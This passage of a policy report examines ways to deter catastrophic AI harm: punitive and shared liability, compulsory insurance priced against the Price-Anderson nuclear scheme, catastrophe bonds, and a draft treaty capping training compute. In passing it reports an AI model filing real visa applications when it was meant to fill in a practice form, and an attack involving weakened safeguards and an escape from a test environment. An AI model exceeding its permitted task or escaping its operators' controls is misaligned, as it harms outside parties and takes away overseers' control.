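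This depends on catastrophes having fairly frequent warnings. If the chance of a warning incident were below 2 percent, even taking everything the firm owned would not make the precaution worthwhile. A court must also estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. An estimate of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would shrink the award from $45 billion to $4.5 billion. Expert opinion on AI risk varies at least that much. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth of the experts put it at 25 percent or more.

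American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An incident that caused $10 million of damage would normally support less than $100 million in punitive damages, although the Court has allowed judges to consider the harm that could have followed.

Some near misses have no victim with a loss to claim. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Weil's approach would do little here unless a new law let the government sue.

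Anthropic itself disclosed the episode. If disclosure could lead to a $45 billion award, the next developer might be tempted to keep quiet. Punitive damages would therefore need to be accompanied by strong reporting duties and whistleblower protection. Federal agencies took a small step in October by defining a "control near-miss" as an event that presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of an AI agent escaping its operator's controls. But their guidance is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

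### Making the industry pay what one firm cannot

Friedman would instead have the other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible firm can't. He models this "shared residual liability" on the funds through which American insurers cover the customers of a failed rival. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its compute, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

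If one firm paid $100 billion towards $1 trillion of harm, the rest of the industry would owe $900 billion. At a 1 percent risk, the other developers would expect to pay $9 billion. The firm would still expect to pay only $1 billion, but its rivals would have good reason to press it to buy the $3 billion precaution, or even to pay for it themselves. This would be true even if they could raise only $400 billion between them, because their expected cost of $4 billion would still exceed the price of the precaution.

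Rivals can only act on risks they know about, and AI companies guard their secrets closely. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and share safety tools, and suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that this is legal. Each company may still hope that the others will pay. The proposed formula could also weaken the incentive to be careful, because it relies on compute and revenue, which measure size more than safety. A large, cautious developer might owe more than a small, reckless one.

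Spreading the cost could encourage a firm to take more risks. Friedman would deal with this mainly by making the responsible firm exhaust its own money first. He also considers asking other AI companies to contribute sooner, as a loan, if the firm's collapse would disrupt safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. But a catastrophe caused by one AI company would probably reduce the value of all of them, so the industry would have less money to compensate victims.

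### Causation, delay and foreign developers

Under all of these proposals, a victim must be able to connect the harm to a particular developer. That may be hard if, for example, a terrorist makes a pathogen with help from two chatbots and a textbook. The developers will each argue that the attack would have happened without them, or that the terrorist alone is to blame. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and think that AI companies should bear similar responsibility for misuse. This would address the second argument, but victims would still have to prove that the model made a difference.

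Deterrence weakens when victims cannot always prove causation. If victims of the $1 trillion catastrophe could prove it only a quarter of the time, even a developer rich enough to pay in full would expect to pay $2.5 billion, so it would reject the $3 billion precaution.

Delay has a similar effect. A firm that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year treats a $1 billion payment due in ten years as a cost of about $390 million today. By the time the payment is due, the managers who took the risk may have left and the company may no longer exist. The model bill would give victims six years to sue after they discover an injury, which helps when harm goes unnoticed at first but not when the company is gone.

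A victim may be unable to collect damages from a foreign developer. An American court could order a Chinese company to pay, but the victim might be able to collect only from the company's American assets, and a company that gives its model's weights away online may have none. A government could require foreign developers to deposit money before they sell services in its market, but that would not affect free downloads. Domestic developers would also bear a cost that their foreign competitors avoided.

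### Washington turns to liability

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. This was a change of emphasis from March, when the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) urged Congress to avoid "open-ended liability", though in a passage about protecting children. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. A week later he told CNBC that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was to blame for the Hugging Face attack, according to JawaPos' *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026).

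On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The one-page accord commits the companies to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". But if Kierans and colleagues are right about voluntary standards, a victim could cite the accord in court as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

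On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new AI task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late reports or a failure to repair harm, but it did not specify any penalty. The Justice Department then set up its own task force to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. In December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI controls. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) stresses that the guidance is not a new criminal law.

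This policy works only if existing law is strong enough, and lawyers doubt that it is. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle how careful developers must be, or whether the developer or the user pays when an agent causes harm.

Several members of Congress have drafted liability rules for AI developers. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would allow negligence and strict-liability claims against developers and prevent contracts from unreasonably limiting those claims (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). Another Senate proposal would create a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third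 parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Her party will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so her bill may get a more serious hearing.

### The case for and against a shield

A liability shield would limit or remove a company's duty to pay for harm. Bessent says the laboratories are asking for such a shield, which he calls a "blank check". OpenAI did support an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms. Amodei made a much narrower request in September, for a waiver covering certain conversations about safety while companies worked on voluntary standards. The waiver would not by itself excuse Anthropic from compensating victims, and his later legislative proposals keep civil liability.

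Supporters of a liability shield worry that unpredictable lawsuits would discourage useful work. Kierans and colleagues point to American nuclear power, where Congress capped liability in 1957 at the amount of insurance available to the industry. They think a similar cap could reward AI developers that accept strict safety certification, but admit that it would not limit the damage an accident can cause. A cap also weakens deterrence, just as a firm's inability to pay full damages does. In the worked example, capping liability at $20 billion would reduce the firm's expected payment from $1 billion to $200 million.

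The case for protecting companies that report incidents is stronger. On 12 November the White House task force discussed relaxing enforcement after cyberattacks, but accounts differ on who would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* refers to providers of critical infrastructure, while Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* refers to companies whose defences AI overwhelmed. Relief for these victims would leave AI developers' incentives largely unchanged. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says officials wanted agencies to limit liability for 12 months so AI companies would report serious incidents. That could also protect the developers whose models caused the incidents. A law could avoid this by barring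 regulators from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting victims sue over the harm.

### When liability would stop a project

A developer that cares only about money will abandon a project if it expects to pay more in damages than the project earns. Suppose a project carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, and no precaution can remove that risk. A developer that expected to pay in full would face $10 billion in expected damages, so it would drop the project if it would earn $8 billion in profit but continue if it would earn $20 billion. A firm worth $100 billion could pay for at most a tenth of the harm, so it would drop the project only if it would earn less than $1 billion. Frontier developers hope to earn far more than that, so liability alone would probably make them spend more on safety without making them stop.

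If a catastrophe killed everyone, no court would remain to award damages. A developer concerned only with paying damages would therefore ignore the risk of extinction, however high. The article on Common Dreams concludes that only licensing, independent testing and the power to halt a project beforehand can deal with harm on this scale. Weil's punitive damages could make a developer pay something for this risk before a catastrophe, but only after a smaller incident.

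A large judgment could bankrupt a developer, but another company might buy its chips and models and continue the work. A court can also order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm. Someone would have to sue first and persuade a judge that serious harm was likely, which would be difficult with a model still in training. If the law required developers to have insurance, an insurer could stop the work sooner by refusing cover.

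## Compulsory liability insurance

Liability law lets a developer start work that might cause more harm than it could ever pay for. A compulsory insurance law would make the developer find someone who can pay before it starts. Nearly every US state already requires this of car owners, and federal law requires it of nuclear power stations. For frontier AI it could work like this:

1. The legislature sets a minimum amount of cover and decides who needs it, for instance any company planning a training run above a compute threshold.
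2. An insurer examines the company's models, security and plans.
3. The insurer sets a premium and conditions, such as outside testing before each release.
4. It monitors the company while the policy runs, and can demand changes or a higher premium.
5. If no insurer will offer cover, the company can't legally do the work.

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes one-year insurance policies that cover a company's work as a whole. The insurer would have to reassess the company after a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights or an unexpected capability. The government would set the amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so officials would not have to judge which models were safe. Weil prefers insurers to private certifiers because an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a developer.

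The authorities would also need a way to find companies operating without insurance. A cloud company could ask for proof of insurance before renting out enough chips for a large training run. Developers with their own data centres would have to show proof to an inspector or a permit office.

### What the premium pays for

An insurer's premium has to cover its likely claims, its running costs and the money it keeps in reserve:

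premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for capital

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. The charge for capital pays investors for the risk of losing the money they keep ready for a large claim.

Car insurers can estimate all this quite well. An insurer with 100,000 drivers, each with a 5 percent chance of a crash in a year, can expect about 5,000 crashes. The actual total will rarely differ from that by more than 3 percent, so the insurer needs little spare capital and can use last year's claims to predict next year's fairly well.

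Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. If five developers each had a 0.1 percent yearly risk of causing one, all five would go ten years without a catastrophe about 19 times in 20. If the yearly risk were 6 percent each, this would still happen almost one time in 20. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore leave an insurer very unsure of the risk.

Investors charge heavily for this kind of uncertainty. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that for AI catastrophes they would want the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If the expected loss were 2 percent of the cover, the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the cover every year. The table uses five times the expected loss and assumes $20 million of expenses for a $10 billion policy that pays either in full or not at all.

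| Yearly chance of a claim | Expected loss | Charge for capital | Premium with expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $500 million | $620 million |
| 2% | $200 million | $1 billion | $1.22 billion |
| 5% | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $3.02 billion |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows. If several insurers competed, the developer would probably buy from the one with the lowest estimate, which might be the one that had most underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that established insurers seem to have learned to charge more for uncertain risks, which reduces the problem.

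Solvency rules might not catch the mistake. EU insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable risks with 99.5 percent confidence. An insurer that put the chance of a claim at 0.1 percent a year could pass that test with almost no capital set aside for it, since it would expect no claim in 99.9 percent of years.

Compulsory cover could still change a developer's decisions. The firm worth $100 billion that rejects a $3 billion precaution against a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion of harm would have more reason to take it if the law required insurance and the insurer dropped the premium in return. At the table's rate of six times the expected loss, about $33 billion of cover would cost the firm $2 billion. Avoiding that premium and its own expected loss of $1 billion would just cover the price of the precaution. If the insurer charged only the expected loss, the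 firm would need $200 billion of cover for the same effect.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, limiting liability for nuclear accidents to encourage private investment. The act also ensures that money up to the limit is available. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owners of each site now buy $500 million of private liability insurance. All of it comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies.

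If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to about $15 billion, and a 5 percent surcharge can bring the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion. Nobody has to pay above that limit unless Congress decides otherwise.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners accept all liability for damage to the public in return for the limit, and they waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. But victims of a very large accident might wait years for all their money. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

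The first layer has worked well. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private cover then available. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

The limit also looks low beside the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the worst accident of recent decades. Damage to the public from the disaster has exceeded $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The limit for a similar accident involving three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the Act a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay to insure against its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get paid faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

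The average nuclear site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for $500 million of insurance, or 0.3 percent of the amount covered. At AI Frontiers' rate of 10 to 14 percent, the same cover for an AI catastrophe would cost $50 million to $70 million. Much of the difference probably comes from the nuclear regulator's close supervision and decades of experience with reactors.

Insurers also do some supervising. According to a blog post by Reddy, American Nuclear Insurers used loss-prevention engineers, and the shared second layer of insurance gave reactor owners a reason to watch one another. Reddy thinks this partly explains why the owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. But government inspectors were checking the same reactors, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety record is due to insurance.

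A similar scheme for AI would have far fewer members. To raise $15 billion, five frontier developers would have to contribute $3 billion each, which the largest could probably afford. To raise $1 trillion, they would have to contribute $200 billion each.

### When insurance makes companies safer

In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed adapting the nuclear model to AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, not its customers or suppliers, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to work out how disasters might happen, monitor developers, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter rules. He sees this as a complement to regulation, not a substitute.

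Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that hopes to profit from AI insurance, although it did not fund his 2025 paper. The paper addresses the main objection to his idea, which is that insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. This problem is known as moral hazard. Insurers can respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging more for risky behaviour, inspecting the company or refusing cover. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard and the company was already taking too little care.

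Some of his strongest evidence comes from studies of environmental damage, which have found that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they might cause. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, found that compulsory cover can improve environmental outcomes. But drilling involves many wells and frequent small accidents, so its insurers have much more data for judging risk than an AI insurer would.

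Car insurers have also reduced risk by jointly funding a research institute that develops safety technology and tests how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout argues that this was fairly easy to organise because three insurers had 80 percent of the market. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that car insurers offer safety training and use devices that record how customers drive. An AI insurer could pay for safety research in the same way. A developer has less reason to do so alone, since its rivals would share the benefits.

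Critics of the idea have also found failures, in which insurers cut prices to win customers, accepted box-ticking instead of real safety measures, or encouraged companies to hide information. Cyber insurance may be especially prone to encouraging secrecy because it grew out of lawsuits. Lawfare cites a 2015 study in which companies whose data had been stolen spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the theft. An insurer that pays the legal bills may save money by keeping an investigator's findings secret, even if other companies then repeat the mistake. Trout prefers strict liability partly because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

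He concludes that insurance helps least when a product harms its buyers, because they can take their business elsewhere. It should help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders. Managers tend to neglect a danger that nobody has seen yet, but they have to pay a premium out of this year's budget.

Trout finds little sign that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe), and puts more weight on their race for market share and their founders' overconfidence. This view is reasonable for losses of a few billion dollars. But no developer could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, and Trout's plan requires insurance cover large enough to matter in such cases.

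Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, with a high coverage limit. A broader requirement with a low limit would mostly insure routine harms that developers already have reason to prevent. He would have all the major developers use one specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly. He would also ban "pure captives", insurers that a single company owns and uses to insure itself. These recommendations rest mainly on economic theory. Trout did not try to measure how much safer insurance would make AI, and he calls for a fuller review of the evidence.

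### The cover on sale in 2026

Insurers already sell some AI policies, but the cover is small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, specialist insurers think the biggest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

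Ordinary business policies may not fill the gap. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. Insurers are starting to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) says that state insurance commissioners have reportedly approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

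The broker Marsh called the exclusions a "backward step" in a letter to leading insurers, and it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, so the dispute affects frontier developers only indirectly. But it suggests that many insurers are not yet confident that they can price even ordinary AI losses.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, its prospectus warned that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast. But Anthropic has already had a loss that its insurance did not fully cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a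 worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The settlement was 30 times the limit of Munich Re's policy.

Even small policies may do some good, because insurers often test a model before covering it, which gives investors and regulators a rough outside audit. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer might in some cases refuse to cover a company's executives for the consequences of a safety problem that its own staff had reported under the White House accord. That would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from reporting it.

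### Ways to find more cover

Developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. According to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, the mutual also encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a later article by Dattani and the same co-authors (2026), proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research.

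Developers might set up a mutual insurer even if no law specifically required one. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that if each developer had to help pay for the others' catastrophes, they would want to insure themselves together, as many of the largest American law firms do. But a mutual has only its members' money, which might shrink just when victims needed it. If insurance were compulsory, a new developer might also need its established rivals' permission to compete. A law could require the mutual to accept any company that met published standards.

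Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors would put cash into a separate fund and receive yearly payments from the developer. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. In an example from AI Frontiers, five laboratories each pay $10 million a year. If those payments equalled 10 to 14 percent of the cover, they would buy $350 million to $500 million of it. The market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

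The hardest part of designing the bond is deciding when it pays out. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI gaining access to a set amount of resources without permission, would be quicker but might miss a disaster that took another form. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, riskier developers would pay investors more, based on an independent safety index that doesn't exist yet. A catastrophe would probably also lower the price of AI shares, so investors who held both could lose money on the bond and the shares at the same time.

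Only a government could cover much larger losses. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme in which private insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The Treasury can later recover some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance, and total payouts are limited to $100 billion a year. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining this approach with the nuclear model, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal support for extreme ones.

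*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge each developer a risk-based fee for cover, because free cover would weaken developers' reasons to be careful. The government would estimate each developer's risk by surveying experts, including those who work for the developers. To encourage honesty, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, then rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. The method might still fail if developers agreed on low answers beforehand, since all would benefit from lower fees.

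The government could also make insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary AI catastrophe. The Treasury already runs a yearly exercise like this for terrorism, in which it describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers in the terrorism programme to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane onto data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud company. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want a similar exercise for AI, and point out that at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond to the terrorism one and that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

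In these exercises, insurers assume that an attack has happened and estimate the damage. They therefore learn about the size of the claim but not its probability, and the expected loss depends on both. The whole range in the premium table, from $80 million to $3 billion, comes from differences in that probability. The exercises might still persuade more insurers to enter the market, and governments could use them to decide which defences to build.

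| Remedy | Who provides the money | Possible scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | The developers | About $15 billion if five paid $3 billion each | One disaster could hurt every member |
| Catastrophe bonds | Outside investors | $350 million to $500 million at first | Hard to define when they pay |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, with some recovery later | Up to $100 billion a year on the terrorism model | Less reason for care unless fees reflect risk |
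| Compulsory pricing exercise | Nobody, as it pays no claims | Millions of dollars a year to run | Says little about how likely a disaster is |

None of these would pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil accepts this, and would use compulsory insurance only for losses that private capital can cover. He argues that it would also reduce the larger risks, because good security, containment and monitoring help prevent both kinds of loss. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this, since it involved weakened safeguards and an escape from a test environment. But an insurer with $10 billion at stake has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $1 trillion. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

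### A ban or a formality

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted or introduced legislation requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems hold liability insurance. The European Commission left that requirement out of its 2022 liability proposal, which it later withdrew.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors. Weil says an amendment could add an insurance requirement. Anthropic's draft federal bill includes testing, incident reports and outside evaluators, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) does not list insurance among the bill's requirements. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*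 (2026) describes Senate talks about a duty to take reasonable precautions.

An earlier debate suggests that the effect of an insurance duty would depend heavily on its details. In 2023, partly in response to calls for a pause in AI development, the economist Robin Hanson proposed "foom liability", named after the slang for an AI rapidly becoming extremely powerful. The developer would owe extra damages if an AI caused harm under conditions that might also lead to a foom, such as its owner failing to monitor it, much as in Weil's proposal for near misses.

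The blogger Peter McCluskey first thought Hanson's idea amounted to a near-total ban. He then came to see it as a modest improvement on a pause, and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories should have to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Assuming that countries agreed on such a rule, he guessed how it might turn out:

- **A leaky ban (55 percent).** Insurers refuse to cover risky work, but some developers find ways to avoid the definition of it. Progress slows by one to five years, and more reckless developers may take the lead.
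- **Little effect (20 percent).** Companies insure themselves or pay the premium and carry on.
- **A useful delay (10 percent).** Insurers first want more than $10 billion for a policy, then sell some for $3 billion as safety improves.
- **An oligopoly (10 percent).** Only a handful of rich companies can afford cover.
- **A permanent ban (5 percent).** No insurer will cover the work, and the authorities enforce the rule strictly.

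McCluskey calls these numbers vague intuitions, but the market in 2026 makes his first outcome easier to imagine. If a law required $10 billion of private cover tomorrow, developers could not buy it and would have to stop development or break the law, so legislators would have imposed a moratorium, perhaps unintentionally. If insurers did offer the cover, it would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year at AI Frontiers' rates. Anthropic could probably pay that, since its reported computing commitments average about $52 billion a year, but most start-ups could not.

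A legislature could avoid an accidental ban by copying Price-Anderson, which requires only as much cover as private insurers will sell. For AI that might now mean policies of $50 million or so, which would hardly affect a frontier developer's decisions. The amount might not rise quickly. Private cover for nuclear sites has grown more slowly than inflation, from $140 million in 1979 to $500 million.

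Self-insurance could also turn the duty to insure into a formality. The Price-Anderson Act lets reactor owners self-insure for the first layer if the regulator agrees, according to the text on OpenJurist. A frontier developer could easily show $10 billion of assets, but it would only be promising money that it would already owe victims under liability law, and no outsider would have examined its work.

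The rules would also have to deal with foreign insurers. McCluskey expects some countries to accept policies from companies that could never pay a large claim, and developers could move there. He thinks the risks that worry him most would need an international insurance agreement, which he expects to be slightly harder to implement well than a direct ban.

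## Treaties that cap AI development

A national ban on large training runs applies only within one country, so developers could move abroad and foreign rivals could carry on. A treaty could apply one limit in every country that joined and let members check on one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest draft so far. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global halt. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until, among other things, researchers had spent years showing that they could make AI systems reliably do what people intend, which could take decades.

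### Who would run the MIRI agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement, because most frontier development takes place there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore aims for worldwide membership. Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, which would give other countries a reason to join.

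An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would set policy and approve the budget by agreement of both members. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, check what they were doing and enforce the limits on research. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore block a lasting reduction in the cap, even if better algorithms had made it too loose.

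Scher and colleagues deliberately give the technical body few powers. The United States and China would each keep running their own inspections and intelligence gathering, so neither would have to rely on the body to tell whether the other was complying. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

### The limits on training

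The draft has separate limits for new models, for models that already exist and for groups of chips:

| What the limit applies to | Limit | Above the limit | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models this size have seemed harmless |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned | Slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, with some margin for better algorithms |
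| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned | Many such models are already public, but changing them greatly takes a lot of compute |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Must be at a declared, monitored site | Few individuals own this many, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they cap training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap low, at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and too high a cap could be disastrous. The cap is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, exceeded it, taking about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

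Under the ban, companies could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as of mid-2025. The technical body could also exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above the cap.

A developer that wanted to train a model between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would go through these steps:

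1. Its government sends the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. American and Chinese inspectors come to the site and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. Both sets of inspectors approve the run in writing.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

The inspectors would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices, but they would see much of what a developer wants to keep secret. A Chinese inspector could also delay an American company's training run, or an American inspector a Chinese company's, and either government could easily use such a delay as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute.

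### Gathering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it under monitoring at a declared site and give the technical body a register of the chips. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres within weeks. They concede that gathering the smaller clusters could take longer because countries might have to build somewhere to put them, which makes the 120-day deadline look optimistic.

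By their calculation, 16 H100s running very efficiently would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. At a slower 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, the same cluster would take 18 days and about five years. Either way, a single cluster this small is poorly suited to breaking the cap.

Several small clusters linked together would be a greater problem. About 320 H100s can perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, so a cheat would need to link only 20 clusters of 16, the largest size that escapes monitoring. The draft forbids this, but someone would have to detect it. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They still suggest that the limit may have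 to fall to eight.

### Restricting research

The draft's most unusual provision bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a cap on compute would not last without them.

By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would match today's 10<sup>24</sup> model in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then use unmonitored chips to train, in weeks, a model that the treaty was written to prevent. Compute requirements may fall more slowly for small training runs, where researchers have measured much smaller gains in efficiency.

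Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of a jump like that. Researchers might also find a wholly different way of building AI that needs few chips, in which case inspectors would learn very little from counting chips.

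A ban on research is much harder to verify than a cap on compute. An inspector can find a data centre by its size and power use, but a new algorithm may begin as a few pages of notes and a test on a legal cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, and their plan relies on that number being small. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

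Inspectors could also check declared training runs against the approved list of methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. The technical body would also test the models trained below the cap. If these models improved from year to year with the same compute, somebody was probably breaking the research ban. Both checks work only on declared runs, though, and a government that kept its best researchers on a secret project would not declare that project's runs.

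### Miotti's treaty and a milder alternative

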